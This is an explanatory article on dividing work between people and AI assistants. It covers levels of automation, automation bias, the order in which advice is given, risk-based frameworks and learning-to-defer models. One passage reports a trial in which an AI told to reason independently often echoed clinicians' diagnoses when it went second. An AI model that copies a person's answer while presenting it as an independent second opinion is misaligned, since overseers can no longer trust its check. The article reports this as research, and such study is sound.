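# When an AI assistant should automate a task, collaborate on it, or challenge the human's choice

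## What it means to automate, collaborate or challenge

An AI assistant is a program, now usually run on a large language model, that helps people with work such as writing, looking things up, filling in forms, reading scans or choosing between options. Whoever builds or buys one has to decide how much of the work it should take over. It can automate a task by doing it alone, collaborate by doing part of it while a person does the rest, or leave the task to the person and challenge their choice when they seem to be making a mistake. Engineers and psychologists have studied versions of this decision since the middle of the twentieth century, first for air traffic control and remote-controlled machinery, and more recently for software that diagnoses patients and drafts documents.

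An employee comes back from a trip and needs to claim expenses for a taxi, a hotel and a restaurant dinner that included two bottles of wine. If the assistant reads the receipts, sorts them into categories and files the claim, and the employee hears of it only when the money arrives, the assistant has automated the task, because no person decided that case. If the assistant drafts the form and asks what the dinner was for, and the employee corrects a category and submits it, the two have collaborated. If the employee fills in the form alone and is about to send it when the assistant objects that company policy does not cover wine, the assistant has challenged the employee's choice. The employee may then delete the wine, explain that a client was present, or send the claim as it stands. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) call roles much like these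 autonomous, assistive (or collaborative) and adversarial.

Automating, collaborating and challenging differ in who makes the final decision, and the amount of work the assistant does is a poor guide to that. An assistant may write nearly all of an expense claim and still be collaborating, provided the employee really decides whether to send it. An employee who approves forty draft claims without reading them is collaborating in name only. If the expense system refuses every claim that includes wine, the refusal is automation, even though it looks like a challenge, because the system has made the final decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) makes a similar distinction for research teams that include AI, where a program acting as critic may find a problem without having the authority to stop the work. The paper also warns that human approval becomes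 ceremonial unless the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation.

### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

The classic treatment of how to divide work between people and machines is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report on air traffic control by ten psychologists. It compared people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once.

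Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each function to whichever party, human or machine, performs it better. It was published with a warning that the future abilities of machines could not be foreseen, and several of the abilities it credits to humans, such as pattern perception, now describe machines as well. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) argues that the list has lasted because it captures the main regularity of automation in a very simple form: where the machine surpasses the person, the machine gets the job. The paper also recounts objections to the list. It gives no guidance on tasks that both parties do well or that neither does well, and it treats the division as fixed. Some critics reject the whole exercise as resting on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing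 anything else. They argue that the machine changes what the remaining people have to do and gives them new weaknesses that nobody planned for.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A fully autonomous vehicle was out of reach at the time, so they drew up ten levels of automation to describe the stages between manual control and full autonomy. The table below follows the short version reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), with the expense claim added as an illustration.

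| Level | What the computer does | The expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The employee fills in the form unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The assistant shows every category the taxi fare could go in |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shortlists two categories |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends "local travel" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It files the claim once the employee agrees |
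| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It will file at five o'clock unless the employee cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It files and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It files and answers questions afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | It files and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It files, and the employee has no say |

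Levels 2 to 5 are forms of collaboration, and levels 7 to 10 are automation. Level 6 is borderline because a busy employee who never reads the message has in effect decided nothing. Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", according to Johnson and colleagues, who cite the title of the original table. Later researchers extended the scale to whole jobs.

A job such as an expense claim has several steps, and a single level of automation for the whole job hides the differences between them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. An assistant might fetch every receipt from the employee's inbox unprompted and check the amounts against policy (a high level for gathering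 and analysing), but only suggest what to claim and wait for approval before filing (a low level for deciding and acting). Requiring approval gives the employee only limited protection, though. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. If the assistant leaves out a receipt, the employee never gets to decide whether to claim it.

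None of these schemes properly accommodates a machine that disputes the person's decision. On the ten-level scale, the person can veto the computer at level 6, but there is no level at which the computer objects to the person's decision. Johnson and colleagues observe that in the longer original table only the person makes requests and only the computer reports, so the scheme assumes a supervisor who starts the work and a machine that responds. They include warnings among the ways good teammates help one another that a scale of autonomy overlooks. One could perhaps class a warning as "analysis" in the four-function model, but the model would then record only how much of the analysis the computer does, not whether the result goes against the person.

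The idea of a machine that checks people is nonetheless as old as Fitts's list. The 1951 report argues that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. It proposes that machines monitor people instead, and gives the example of equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Such equipment blocks a choice rather than arguing against it, which suits rules that have no exceptions. Most of the choices an assistant might challenge, such as those about the wine and the client, are not governed by rules of that kind.

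### Person alone, AI alone, and the two together

Researchers test whether an arrangement works by comparing up to three scores on the same cases: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. The result is called augmentation if the person does better with the AI than without it, and complementarity (some papers call it synergy) if the two together do better than either alone.

Suppose an accounts clerk has to judge whether company policy allows each of 100 expense items. The clerk alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 85 right, and the clerk with the AI's advice gets 80 right. This is augmentation, because the clerk does better with the AI than without it. It is not complementarity, because the company would have had five more correct judgements by using the AI alone.

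| Who is right when working alone | Items | Right after the clerk sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | 62 |
| Only the AI | 23 | 15 |
| Only the clerk | 8 | 3 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The clerk and the AI disagree on 31 items. On 8 of them the clerk rejects advice that was right, which is under-reliance. On 5 the clerk gives up a correct answer to follow advice that was wrong, which is over-reliance. We can learn little about reliance from the 7 items on which both were wrong, because the clerk would have erred on them anyway. Compared with working alone, the clerk gains 15 correct answers and loses 5, a net gain of 10. The clerk overrules the AI 11 times, rightly in 3 cases and wrongly in 8, and so scores 5 below the AI alone. On yes-or-no questions like these, where agreement leaves the answer unchanged, complementarity requires the person's correct overrides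 to outnumber the mistaken ones. A clerk who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own answer would have scored 93.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) conclude from several datasets that people cannot tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough. This fits the human-AI experiments that Afroogh and colleagues cite, in which human-AI pairs on average did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone.

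A study with only two of the three scores can therefore leave open whether the human and AI together do better than either alone. According to *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), research on AI in medical imaging has largely compared doctors alone with doctors who have AI. That comparison can establish augmentation but not complementarity. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), clinicians with traditional resources reached 75% accuracy, and those who worked with an AI reached 82% or 85%, depending on the order of work. These figures alone show that the AI helped the clinicians, but we would also need the AI's own score on those cases to tell whether the clinicians added anything to the AI.

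### Errors of omission and commission

Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the assistant labels a private dinner as client entertainment, and the employee submits the claim despite having been at the dinner and knowing it was private. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an employee who has stopped comparing receipts by hand, because the assistant normally flags duplicates, misses one that the assistant fails to flag.

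Omission is the harder of the two to study because there is no bad advice to trace the error to. An experiment that counts how often people accept wrong recommendations will not detect it. Omission is also the error to worry about when an assistant's job is to challenge. People who have come to expect objections may read silence as approval, and a mistake the assistant misses is then less likely to be caught than it would be without the assistant.

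Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because the resulting mistake looks like an ordinary human one. But making people warier of the AI across the board will lead them to follow less of its right advice as well as less of its wrong advice. In the clerk's case, the AI is right on 23 of the 31 disputed items, so general wariness would cause more mistakes than it prevented. Wariness helps when people reserve it for cases where the AI is likely to be wrong.

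### Advice before, during or after the person's judgement

An assistant can give its view before the person has looked at the case, while they are working on it, or after they have reached a conclusion, which makes it a second opinion. The timing affects both what people do and what researchers can measure.

Many experiments ask participants for a judgement before and after they see advice, a design known as the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, uses this design. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on workers who received recommendations from an AI with 85% accuracy, explains why researchers record the first answer. If a worker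 sees the recommendation first and then makes the same choice, researchers can't tell whether the recommendation influenced it. With an earlier answer to compare, they can see whether the worker changed it after seeing the recommendation.

Committing to a first answer seems to change how people treat an AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image. Others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and could then revise it. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed a diagnosis when the AI differed. They also rated the AI as less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower.

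The AI in the study was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who disagreed with it were often wrong. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings at once agreed with it more, but they also accepted its mistakes, and their diagnoses were only marginally better. The order affected how much people relied on the AI but didn't make them much better at judging when to rely on it. The study had 19 participants and used images chosen because experts disagreed about them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to routine work. Earlier experiments with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues review, had mixed results, and one found no effect of order.

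The pattern matters for judge-advisor experiments because a design that makes the influence of advice easy to see may also make that influence smaller than it would be in a product that shows its advice immediately. It also matters for any assistant meant to challenge a person's choice, because the person has usually made up their mind by the time the challenge arrives. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

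In the trial by Everett and colleagues, accuracy was slightly higher when the AI gave its opinion before the clinician (85%) than when it gave it afterwards (82%). The order had a larger effect on the AI's output. The researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently, yet when it went second it often repeated what the clinician had written. The Brighter Side of News reported in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, against 3% when it went first. Two competent diagnosticians can be expected to overlap somewhat, but that would not explain so large a gap. An AI's second opinion is therefore a weaker check than it appears when the AI has already read the clinician's diagnoses.

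One way to avoid the problem is to keep the person and the AI from seeing each other's answers. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In every dataset they examined, this was more accurate than giving the AI's advice to a single person, but it requires a second person's time for each disagreement.

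## Frameworks that choose the AI's role from the task

The levels of automation describe how much a machine does, but they do not specify which level suits a given task. Several recent frameworks offer ways to choose a level based on features of the task, such as how much harm an error would do. Because they start from different features, they sometimes give opposite recommendations for the same task.

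### Sorting tasks by risk and complexity

Afroogh and colleagues sort tasks by risk, meaning the harm an error would do, and by complexity, meaning how much interpretation the task takes. Errors in low-risk tasks are small and easy to reverse, while errors in high-risk tasks can threaten someone's safety. A simple task is routine and has a clear goal, while a highly complex one is ambiguous and has many parts that affect one another. Risk and complexity each have three levels, which gives nine kinds of task.

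| | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | AI works alone (routine time-off requests) | AI does most of the work and people check it now and then (standard reports) | AI contributes ideas and people refine them (brainstorming) |
| Intermediate risk | AI does the work with safeguards and human oversight (basic financial transactions) | AI assists (inspecting infrastructure), or people avoid it (some patients) | AI proposes and people decide (marketing strategy) |
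| High risk | People strictly supervise partial automation (dispensing medicine) | AI flags anomalies and people interpret them (financial audits) | People lead and AI criticises (medical diagnosis) |

Afroogh and colleagues place tasks on a grid of risk and complexity. People take more control as risk rises, and the AI moves from doing the work to helping with it as complexity rises. The corners of the grid give four zones: AI autonomy for simple, low-risk tasks, partnership for complex, low-risk ones, human oversight for simple, high-risk ones, and human leadership with AI criticism for complex, high-risk ones. Challenging the human is the AI's main job only in the last zone. They describe the space between the corners as a continuous spectrum.

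The preferences of the people affected, both those who provide a service and those who receive it, are a further dimension that can override the grid. Parents may want to read bedtime stories themselves, and patients may want a nurse's company even if an AI would diagnose them just as accurately.

Afroogh and colleagues make two inconsistent recommendations in the middle cell. They want AI to assist with infrastructure inspection, which they class as intermediate in risk and moderate in complexity, but they advise doctors to avoid AI altogether for patients at intermediate risk whose condition is very uncertain.

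### Gatekeeper, second opinion or no AI

The advice to avoid AI comes from *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024), a mathematical model of a health service with a specialist and an AI system, both of which make mistakes. The service can use the AI as a gatekeeper that examines every patient first and sends only those it flags to the specialist. It can instead use the AI for a second opinion, or not use it at all. Dai and Singh look for the option with the lowest expected cost, assigning separate costs to each missed case and each unnecessary treatment.

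In this model, a patient's "risk" is the probability, before any examination, that they have the disease. The model accounts for the harm from an error separately, through the two costs. Afroogh and colleagues use "risk" to mean the harm itself, so "intermediate risk" means different things in the two papers.

Gatekeeping misses at least as many cases as a second opinion does, because a sick patient whom the AI clears never meets the specialist. A second opinion leads to at least as many unnecessary treatments, because a gatekeeper clears many healthy people before the specialist can misjudge them. When few patients are ill, most of the possible mistakes are unnecessary treatments, which favours gatekeeping. When many are ill, missed cases matter more, which favours the second opinion. (The paper's conclusion states the two effects the wrong way round, but its proofs give them as here.)

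The case for using no AI depends on what the specialist does when the two disagree. Dai and Singh assume anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first opinion one meets. Suppose the AI finds the disease and the specialist does not. Either the AI has raised a false alarm about a healthy patient, or the specialist has missed a sick one. The model compares the two possibilities:

ratio = (1 − p) × (1 − AI's specificity) ÷ [p × (1 − specialist's sensitivity)]

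Here p is the probability of disease, specificity is the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, and sensitivity is the share of sick patients detected. If the AI goes first, the specialist overrules it with a probability equal to the ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1. If the specialist goes first, the specialist switches to the AI's finding with a probability of 1 divided by the ratio, or always if the ratio is below 1. The same two findings can lead to different treatment depending on who goes first.

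In the paper's worked example, the AI detects 97% of sick patients but clears only 62% of healthy ones. The specialist detects 77% and clears 95%. A missed case costs 150 and an unnecessary treatment 50. For 1,000 patients who each have a 33% chance of disease, the formulas give these results:

| Pathway | Missed cases | Unnecessary treatments | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 76 | 34 | 13,060 |
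| AI as gatekeeper | 84 | 13 | 13,165 |
| AI as second opinion | 62 | 85 | 13,478 |

Using the AI as a gatekeeper prevents 21 unnecessary treatments but misses 8 more cases, and each missed case counts three times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment. With the AI as a second opinion, the specialist catches 14 more cases but also accepts about 30% of the AI's false alarms, so 51 more healthy people receive treatment. The specialist does best alone, but only about 1% better than with the AI as a gatekeeper.

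Dai and Singh report that using no AI is best when the chance of disease is between 31% and 35%. The upper figure is where a second opinion from the AI overtakes gatekeeping, but by their own formulas a second opinion does not overtake the specialist alone until about 37%. The range widens as missed cases become more serious and disappears when they are about as serious as false positives. It also depends on the specialist settling disagreements with the AI in a flawed way, because a specialist who weighed both findings correctly could not do worse with a second opinion.

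The paper's test on patient data is a simulation based on the records of 210 people, 47 of whom had glaucoma. Dai and Singh estimated each person's chance of having the disease from age, eye measurements and similar facts. They then calculated expected costs using assumed levels of accuracy taken from a study of diabetic retinopathy, a different eye disease. When the specialist detected only 60% of cases and missed cases were costly, a highly sensitive AI giving second opinions cut the expected cost by 38% to 68% compared with no AI. Afroogh and colleagues misreport this as a fall of 38% to 68% in missed diagnoses.

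Evidence from clinicians only partly supports the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the three-point advantage of hearing from the AI first could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who heard from the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Clinicians judged every case in both groups, so the trial did not test gatekeeping. The AI also often repeated the diagnoses of clinicians who went first, which casts doubt on the model's assumption that the AI and the specialist judge independently. That assumption is more plausible for software that receives only an image of the eye.

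### What the person knows, and when the AI should ask

In *SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026), the right role for the AI depends on who is doing the task. The framework aims to keep people learning while they use AI, and it builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. Before starting, the user puts the task in one of four groups:

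- Substitute: the user has no relevant knowledge, and the AI could do the task.
- Aid: the user knows part of what the task requires, and the AI helps with the rest through hints, examples and structure.
- Complement: the user could do the task alone, but may hand it to the AI and check the result. (This is a different idea from complementarity.)
- Non-negotiable: the task depends on personal judgement, accountability or a relationship, as mentoring and personnel decisions do. A user who needs help turns to a more experienced person.

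Substitute tasks are the ones people are tempted to automate. Tsim and Gutoreva consider this group the most dangerous because the user cannot judge the output and learns nothing from it. Before anyone automates such a task, they want a test of the AI's ability, a record of its sources and edits, a human veto, and a check that the AI does not simply agree with the user. With practice, a task should move from Substitute to Aid and then to Complement. It can slip back to Aid if the user delegates it so often that the skill fades.

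SCAN relies on people knowing what they don't know, and Tsim and Gutoreva concede that beginners may lack that ability. They also say the framework does not suit work under time pressure or in fast-changing conditions. They report no test of whether people who use SCAN learn more or work better.

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual arrangement and put the AI in charge of organising the work. The AI breaks a job into smaller and smaller steps until it or a person could carry out each one. It calls in a person for capability, when a step needs creativity, difficult judgement or physical action; for information, when the person has expertise, private facts or preferences that the AI lacks; or for authority, when someone has to give permission or take responsibility.

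In a test of a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, 16 people planned trips and 16 outlined stories. Each participant worked once with the AI in charge and once with an ordinary assistant that they directed. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with the AI in charge and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. An AI grader gave the stories 68.4 and 58.6, respectively, and human raters also preferred those written with the AI in charge. Participants reported that the stories took less mental effort with the AI in charge, but some felt "carried along" by the system.

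The experiment tested the whole system, including its encouraging tone and step-by-step guidance, so it cannot show how much each condition contributed. It also had no AI-only group, which leaves open whether calling in a person improved on the AI's own work. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to longer or higher-stakes work.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) bases the AI's role on whether people can put the necessary knowledge into words. It recommends instructing the AI while that knowledge is still tacit, and delegating tasks that are self-contained and well understood.

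### Mail, marketing and a feverish child

Below is the advice these frameworks imply for an office sorting its routine mail, a company planning a marketing campaign, and a clinician choosing treatment for a feverish child. Most entries apply a framework's rules to a task that its authors do not discuss.

| | Routine mail | Marketing campaign | Feverish child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afroogh and colleagues | AI sorts it alone | AI proposes, people decide | Clinician leads, AI criticises |
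| Dai and Singh | AI screens it, a person reads what it flags | The model does not apply | AI first, clinician first or no AI, depending on the chance of serious illness |
| Tsim and Gutoreva | AI sorts it, an experienced clerk checks | Depends on what the marketer knows | Clinician decides, with a senior colleague's help if needed |
| Tang and colleagues | AI sorts it and asks for missing facts or permission | AI organises the work and asks for ideas, preferences and approval | AI organises the work, clinician examines the child and authorises treatment |

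All four frameworks would allow an AI to sort most of the mail, but they differ on what people should do. Under SCAN, an experienced clerk would check the AI's work, while a new clerk who knew part of the job would sort the mail with the AI's help, which would be slower but would teach the clerk the job. Afroogh and colleagues would let the AI sort the mail alone because they consider mistakes minor. This holds for most letters, but not if the AI files a court summons as advertising. Dai and Singh's model can account for the summons by raising the penalty for a missed letter, which narrows the range in which the AI should screen alone.

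Afroogh et al. and Tang et al. both leave final approval of the marketing campaign to people, but they disagree about who organises the work and therefore who filters the options before approval. Under SCAN, an experienced marketer and an intern would get different kinds of help with the same campaign. Dai and Singh's model does not apply to the campaign because it requires a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, which a campaign does not have.

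The sharpest disagreement is about the child. If the chance of a dangerous infection is 2%, the accuracy and costs in Dai and Singh's worked example imply that the AI should examine the child first, and a child it clears would never see a clinician. Afroogh and colleagues would put a clinician in charge because a mistake could kill the child.

The two frameworks conflict less if a missed infection is given more weight. If it counted as 100 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, Dai and Singh's formulas would favour using no AI for any child whose chance of infection was between about 1% and 15%. Both frameworks would then put the clinician in charge, but only Afroogh and colleagues' would add an AI critic.

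The decision would probably be non-negotiable under SCAN, since Tsim and Gutoreva mention a clinician's bedside judgement as something AI cannot supply. An inexperienced clinician should then ask a senior colleague, but some clinics don't have one. The risk grid is also hard to apply to the child, because a fever may come from a cold or from meningitis, and nobody knows how risky the case is until someone has assessed it. If every fever were treated as high-risk, the grid would no longer separate the cases that need a clinician from those that do not.

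### What supports the frameworks

Most of the grid is based on judgement. To support letting AI handle simple, low-risk tasks alone, Afroogh and colleagues mainly cite research in which people said they would be comfortable with it. This helps show whether people would accept automation, but not how well it would work. The evidence for AI as a critic is even weaker. The passage introducing that role cites two works, and one of them, judging by its title, is about "adversarial machine learning", which usually means attacks on AI systems rather than AI that argues with people. Afroogh and colleagues cite no experiment that tests different roles in the same cell, and they say the framework still needs validation.

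They also contradict themselves by writing that nothing justifies people working entirely without AI, because that would neglect a valuable resource. Yet they recommend withholding it from some patients, and they accept that parents may prefer to read bedtime stories themselves. A defender could treat the first statement as a default with exceptions, or point out that in Dai and Singh's simulation a statistical model assigns each patient to a pathway, so software has played a part even when the patient sees only a specialist. Neither reply defends their argument about neglecting a resource, which assumes that adding AI never makes a decision worse.

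More seriously, the grid has no axis for whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Afroogh and colleagues themselves cite evidence that this matters more than the type of task in determining whether a human-AI pair outperforms the better partner alone. If doctors diagnose more accurately than the AI in one hospital and less accurately in another, the grid still assigns doctors to lead and the AI to criticise in both, even though a doctor who overrules the AI in the second hospital will usually be wrong.

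A task's complexity may be a poor guide to whether an AI or a person would do it better. The trial by Everett and colleagues is evidence against the idea that AI is reliably worse at complex tasks. On difficult diagnostic cases, the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual resources.

One could argue for choosing the AI's role by the harm a mistake would do, because that harm stays much the same while the relative ability of AI and people changes with every new model. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that include AI, instead bases what a team can safely delegate on the particular system's current ability, the task's risk and whether qualified reviewers are available. The team can raise or lower the AI's autonomy as these change. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field. Tang and colleagues also have the AI compare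 its strengths with the person's, but this comparison relies on people's ratings of their own abilities, which may be wrong.

The best defence of the grid is that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Afroogh and colleagues accept that preserving people's dignity and sense of purpose may reduce performance somewhat. They also argue that a person may prevent rare, disastrous errors even when the AI is better on average. Testing that claim would take studies that measure severe errors separately, not just average accuracy, and include enough cases for rare errors to appear.

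## Mathematical models of when to automate and when to assist

Risk grids and checklists give the AI one role for a whole type of task, such as expense claims or diagnosis. Mathematical models can be more specific. Some identify the individual cases that a machine should decide alone, and others predict whether a person who sees the AI's advice will do better than either would alone.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

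The simplest of these models is the reject option, which Chow analysed in 1970. A classifier, which is a program that assigns each case to a category, estimates how likely it is to be right. It decides the case itself if the expected harm from an error is less than the burden of asking a person, and otherwise passes the case on.

Suppose a wrong decision on an expense item costs a company £10 and asking the accounts clerk costs £2. Asking costs a fifth as much as an error, so the AI should settle an item only if its chance of being wrong is below 20%. On a yes-or-no question, this means answering yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, no when it is below 20%, and asking the clerk otherwise, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. If asking cost more than £5, the AI would never ask, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most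 half the time.

Wrongly approving an item and wrongly refusing one often have different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule that a classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, unless passing the case on would cost less. If a wrong approval cost £20, a wrong refusal £5 and asking a person £2, the AI should approve items that are more than 90% likely to be allowed, refuse those less than 40% likely, and ask about the rest.

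These models depend on accurate probabilities. An AI that reports 95% confidence on cases where it is right only 70% of the time will decide many that a person should review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category.

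### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case passed on, as if the person were equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with one based on the person's own errors. In their example, a program that detects melanoma is unreliable on a form that lacks pigment. Under Chow's rule, the program would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues called their approach "learning to defer", and proved that the reject option is the special case of it in which the person's expected loss is constant.

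*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best possible rule for cases where all errors are equally bad and asking the person has no downside. The AI should defer if the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right about the case. For example, an AI that is 60% sure about an expense item should decide it without the clerk if the clerk gets only 55% of such items right, but an AI that is 90% sure should pass the item on if the clerk gets 95% right.

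The rule also affects how developers should train the AI. If the clerk is reliable on restaurant bills but poor on foreign taxes, a simple program should specialise in foreign taxes, even if it gets worse at restaurant bills. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where a simple classifier trained on both would probably do badly on both. Training the classifier together with the deferral rule lets it concentrate on the group that the expert doesn't handle well.

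To learn when to defer to a person, a program needs records of the person's decisions, which were often made without AI. Methods that use these records assume that the person will decide the deferred cases the same way. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box".

People's accuracy varies, though. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when the expert is doing badly. It outperformed standard methods, but the experts in those tests were simulated. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as falling with workload, which matters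 because every deferred case adds to the workload.

Knowing that the AI has deferred may also change people's decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on every photograph. Depending on the photograph, participants learned that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither. Telling them about the deferral but not the prediction made them significantly more accurate.

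The same kind of message had a worse effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians were given descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. The researchers focused on AI predictions that were nearly all wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw those predictions. Replacing the predictions with a message that the model was deferring recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to treat conditions that needed treatment more often than they had without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed that the condition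 could be either present or absent in such cases.

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would probably protect clinicians less well. Neither experiment supports estimating a deferral system's accuracy from old records alone.

### The value of advice and the cost of misusing it

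A system that defers hands over the case and usually keeps its own findings out of the decision. An assistant that collaborates gives its findings to the person, who then has to combine them with what they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how well that works. Their main theorem splits the effect of assistance into two parts:

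improvement over the person alone = value of the AI's information beyond what the person knows − penalty for misusing it

The value is how much the person's expected loss would fall if they used the AI's information perfectly. The penalty measures how far their actual decisions depart from those they would make with perfect use. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. The theorem holds for squared error and some other measures of loss, but not for a simple count of right and wrong answers.

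The value of an AI's information depends on more than the AI's accuracy. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy ones. Among a million people, 1,000 are sick, and the AI flags 700 of them along with 9,990 healthy people, so a person with one flag has only a 6.5% chance of being sick. If the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent, both will flag 490 sick people and about 100 healthy ones, so a person with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being sick. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, each flag has no value alone but a lot of value when combined with the other.

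The probability rises to 83.1% only if the flags are independent. If the doctor and the AI rely on the same X-ray and always flag the same people, the AI's flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI's flag for independent confirmation, an error called correlation neglect, will believe the probability is 83.1% and will treat about 14 healthy people for every sick one.

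Most real cases fall between these extremes. To measure how much the two sources overlap, Amin and colleagues treat the relevant information as a pool of small clues. The person has some of them, and the AI has some. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI has ten clues and the person knows five of them, the overlap is 0.5, however many other clues the person has.

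One argument is that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves if new systems draw more clues at random from the same pool, because familiar and unfamiliar clues then arrive in the same proportions. Overlap can change if the AI gains access to new kinds of data or if people start paying attention to different things.

### A worked example

Suppose a manager and an AI both estimate how many weeks a project will take. The model measures an estimate's quality by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Experience with past projects gives a starting estimate with a precision of 1. The manager's information has precision h, the AI's has precision a, and the overlap between the two is k.

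A manager who neglects correlation weights the three estimates by their precisions, which would be correct if they were independent. The expected squared error is then:

(1 + h + a(1 + 2k)) ÷ (1 + h + a)²

Amin and colleagues write this as 1/T + 2ka/T², where T is 1 + h + a. The first term is the loss the manager would have if the estimates were independent, and the second is the extra loss due to overlap. The manager alone has an expected loss of 1/(1 + h), and the AI alone has 1/(1 + a). The table gives results for a manager with a precision of 4. Its last column uses the paper's formula for someone who combines the manager's and the AI's estimates perfectly.

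| AI's precision | Overlap | Manager alone | Manager with AI | AI alone | Perfect use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.333 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.333 | 0.199 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.123 |

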